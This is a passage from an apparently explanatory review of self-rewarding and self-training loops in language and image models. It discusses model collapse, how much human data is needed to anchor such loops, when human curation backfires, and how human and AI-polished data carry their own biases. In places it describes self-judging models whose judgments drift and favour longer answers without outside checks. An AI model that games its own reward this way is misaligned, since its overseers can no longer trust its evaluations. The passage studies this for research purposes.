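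The fixed checks did better at keeping the programs running. They sometimes also slowed the loss of correctness, but correctness ended below its starting point in every arrangement that Song and colleagues tried. A compilation check can't detect a program that compiles but does the wrong thing. Song and colleagues describe the fixed checks as "human-style" review, but no person reviewed any code.

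For chat answers, human verdicts would have to serve as the external check that a compiler provides for code. Meta-Rewarding's judge agreed with human rankings less often in the last rounds than after the second, which is a reason to want such verdicts. None of the experiments described here recalibrated the judge with new human verdicts collected during a self-rewarding loop.

### When more human curation backfires

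In a loop with a single model, more selection by people should bring the model closer to what those people want. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, May 2026) shows that this can fail when models train on one another's output. It analyses two models that each train on real data, generated data and data that people have selected. Some of the generated and selected data comes from the other model, whose users may want something different.

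The system provably settles down if each model gets enough real data in every round. The threshold depends on how strongly the models respond to their data, so the theorem doesn't give a percentage that developers could apply. Above the threshold, the change in alignment relative to training on real data alone grows at most in proportion to the share of generated data.

Where the system settles depends partly on how the models affect each other. Suppose one group of users selects warm-toned pictures from model A, and another selects cool-toned pictures from model B. If A trains on selected pictures from both models, giving it more of this data also gives it more of B's cool pictures. Changes in A also alter B's training data, and the resulting changes in B affect A in later rounds.

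Zhang and colleagues tried this with image generators on CIFAR-10, using a colour formula in place of human curators. Each model first trained on half real and half selected images. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected images per round. Its reward went up when at most 30% of the generated images it trained on came from the cool model, and went down when the share was higher. The extra images also reduced the real share from 50% to 40%, which may have contributed.

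Their theory also allows curation to backfire even when the selected data pushes the model in the right direction. The algebraic example they give for this is weak, because its feedback multiplies changes in one direction by about 1.6 per cycle, so repeated training would move the model away from the resting point the example describes.

They also ran a language test in which one small Qwen model learned to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, each using only inputs from the other's task. The models' scores on their own tasks hardly changed, so the test doesn't show curation backfiring. It does suggest that human-selected data from one kind of task may do little for another, which is relevant to anchoring.

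When a single model judges itself, this result matters mainly if some of the "human" data came from other models. Preference data from the web could easily contain answers that people selected for somebody else's purposes.

### Every round, or now and then?

Developers could add a little human data to every round or a lot every few rounds. No known study directly compares these two schedules. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that stability depends on the starting point and on how the mix changes between rounds, and that the safe share of generated data differs by task. It describes limits on that share within each round but does not compare schedules.

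The closest experiment, in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), repeatedly retrained a GPT-2 model on text without a judge. In one arrangement, three-quarters of each round's documents were new human ones. In a second, every round had 1,000 new human documents but a growing number of generated ones, so the human share fell to half by the fifth round and a third by the tenth. A third used only generated text after the start, and the model collapsed. The first two arrangements added human text in every round, so neither tests what happens during a gap in human data.

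The two-style example gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose the loop trains only on human data in every tenth round and uses none in the other nine. Over time, it uses as much human data as a loop with 10% in every round. If the model imitates perfectly, the long style's share returns to 50% after each human round and climbs to 86% before the next. The share averages 70%, compared with a steady 79% when every round includes 10% human data.

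Periodic anchoring therefore appears to produce a lower average bias but a higher peak, and developers would have to release the model soon after a human round to benefit. The comparison also overstates that benefit, because a round of pure imitation could erase useful things the model had learned from its judge along with the bias. If the model is its own judge, its judgments can also drift over nine rounds without an anchor, and imitating human answers won't necessarily correct them.

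### The price of human data, and its own biases

The version of R-Few that used the least human data needed about 2,300 examples, which developers have to collect only once. Collecting new human writing for every round takes more work. If a loop trains on 5,000 examples per round and 10% of them are new human answers, it needs 500 new human answers each round. At that rate, the 3,200 human answers used to train the first self-rewarding model would last a little over six rounds.

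Verdicts take less work to produce than answers, but finding a small bias takes a lot of them. About a hundred comparisons are enough to detect a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, but detecting the slight preference in the two-style example takes tens of thousands. The judge can make those comparisons itself, but people are needed to confirm that the answers are equally good, and that takes the most work.

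Human verdicts are also biased toward longer answers, which Chen and colleagues think is the likely reason preference training lengthens answers. Recalibrating a judge on such verdicts could replace the model's own length bias with the raters'. Training on human-written answers may instead keep answers shorter. The first self-rewarding model, which was trained on them, wrote answers less than half as long as those its successor wrote after two rounds of DPO.

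Raters also disagree with each other, and the usual practice of taking a majority vote hides this. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the long answer, it wins 60% of pairs with one rater per pair, 65% with a majority of three and 75% with a majority of eleven. The larger the panel, the less the minority's taste shows up in the data. Keeping every individual verdict avoids this, although an ideal update would still favour the majority's style. The choice of raters matters too. Ferbach and colleagues point to a collection of rated AI images whose raters, according to its own documentation, came mostly from rich Western countries.

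Some of the verdicts counted as human may come from models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) examined the peer reviews at a leading AI conference, 21% of which were AI-generated. Those reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and on the importance of the research. Reviewing papers isn't the same as comparing chat answers, but people who rate answers all day have the same temptation to let a model do it.

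The most serious objection is that human writing is itself becoming more uniform. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied over 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026, according to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Researchers measured how much the complexity of writing varies from one text to the next in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. This variation declined in all three after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. On Reddit and in the abstracts, lower variation tended to follow months with more AI-written text. That link was not statistically significant for local news, and variation in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, so the trends alone don't prove that AI caused the decline.

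Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed close to the original, but variation in complexity fell in most cases. Significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%, with the largest when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit texts. One exception was when Llama 3 corrected only grammar and syntax in the abstracts. Variation then rose by about 23%, though the rise was not statistically significant.

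Polishing also shifted the texts in a particular direction. In a further test on texts by writers with known traits, classifiers guessed those traits less accurately after polishing and more often classified the writers as older people. A loop that used such text as its human data would inherit a narrower range of styles and a different average style.

In the two-style example, if AI assistance raised the long style's share of human writing from 50% to 70%, a loop with half human data would settle at 74% instead of 55%. The loop would be just as stable as before, but further from the original human share of 50%.

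Human text from before ChatGPT avoids this problem, which is an argument for replay. But it contains nothing about later events, and a model that trains on the same examples too often can get worse, as Zephyr did when it trained only on old pairs.
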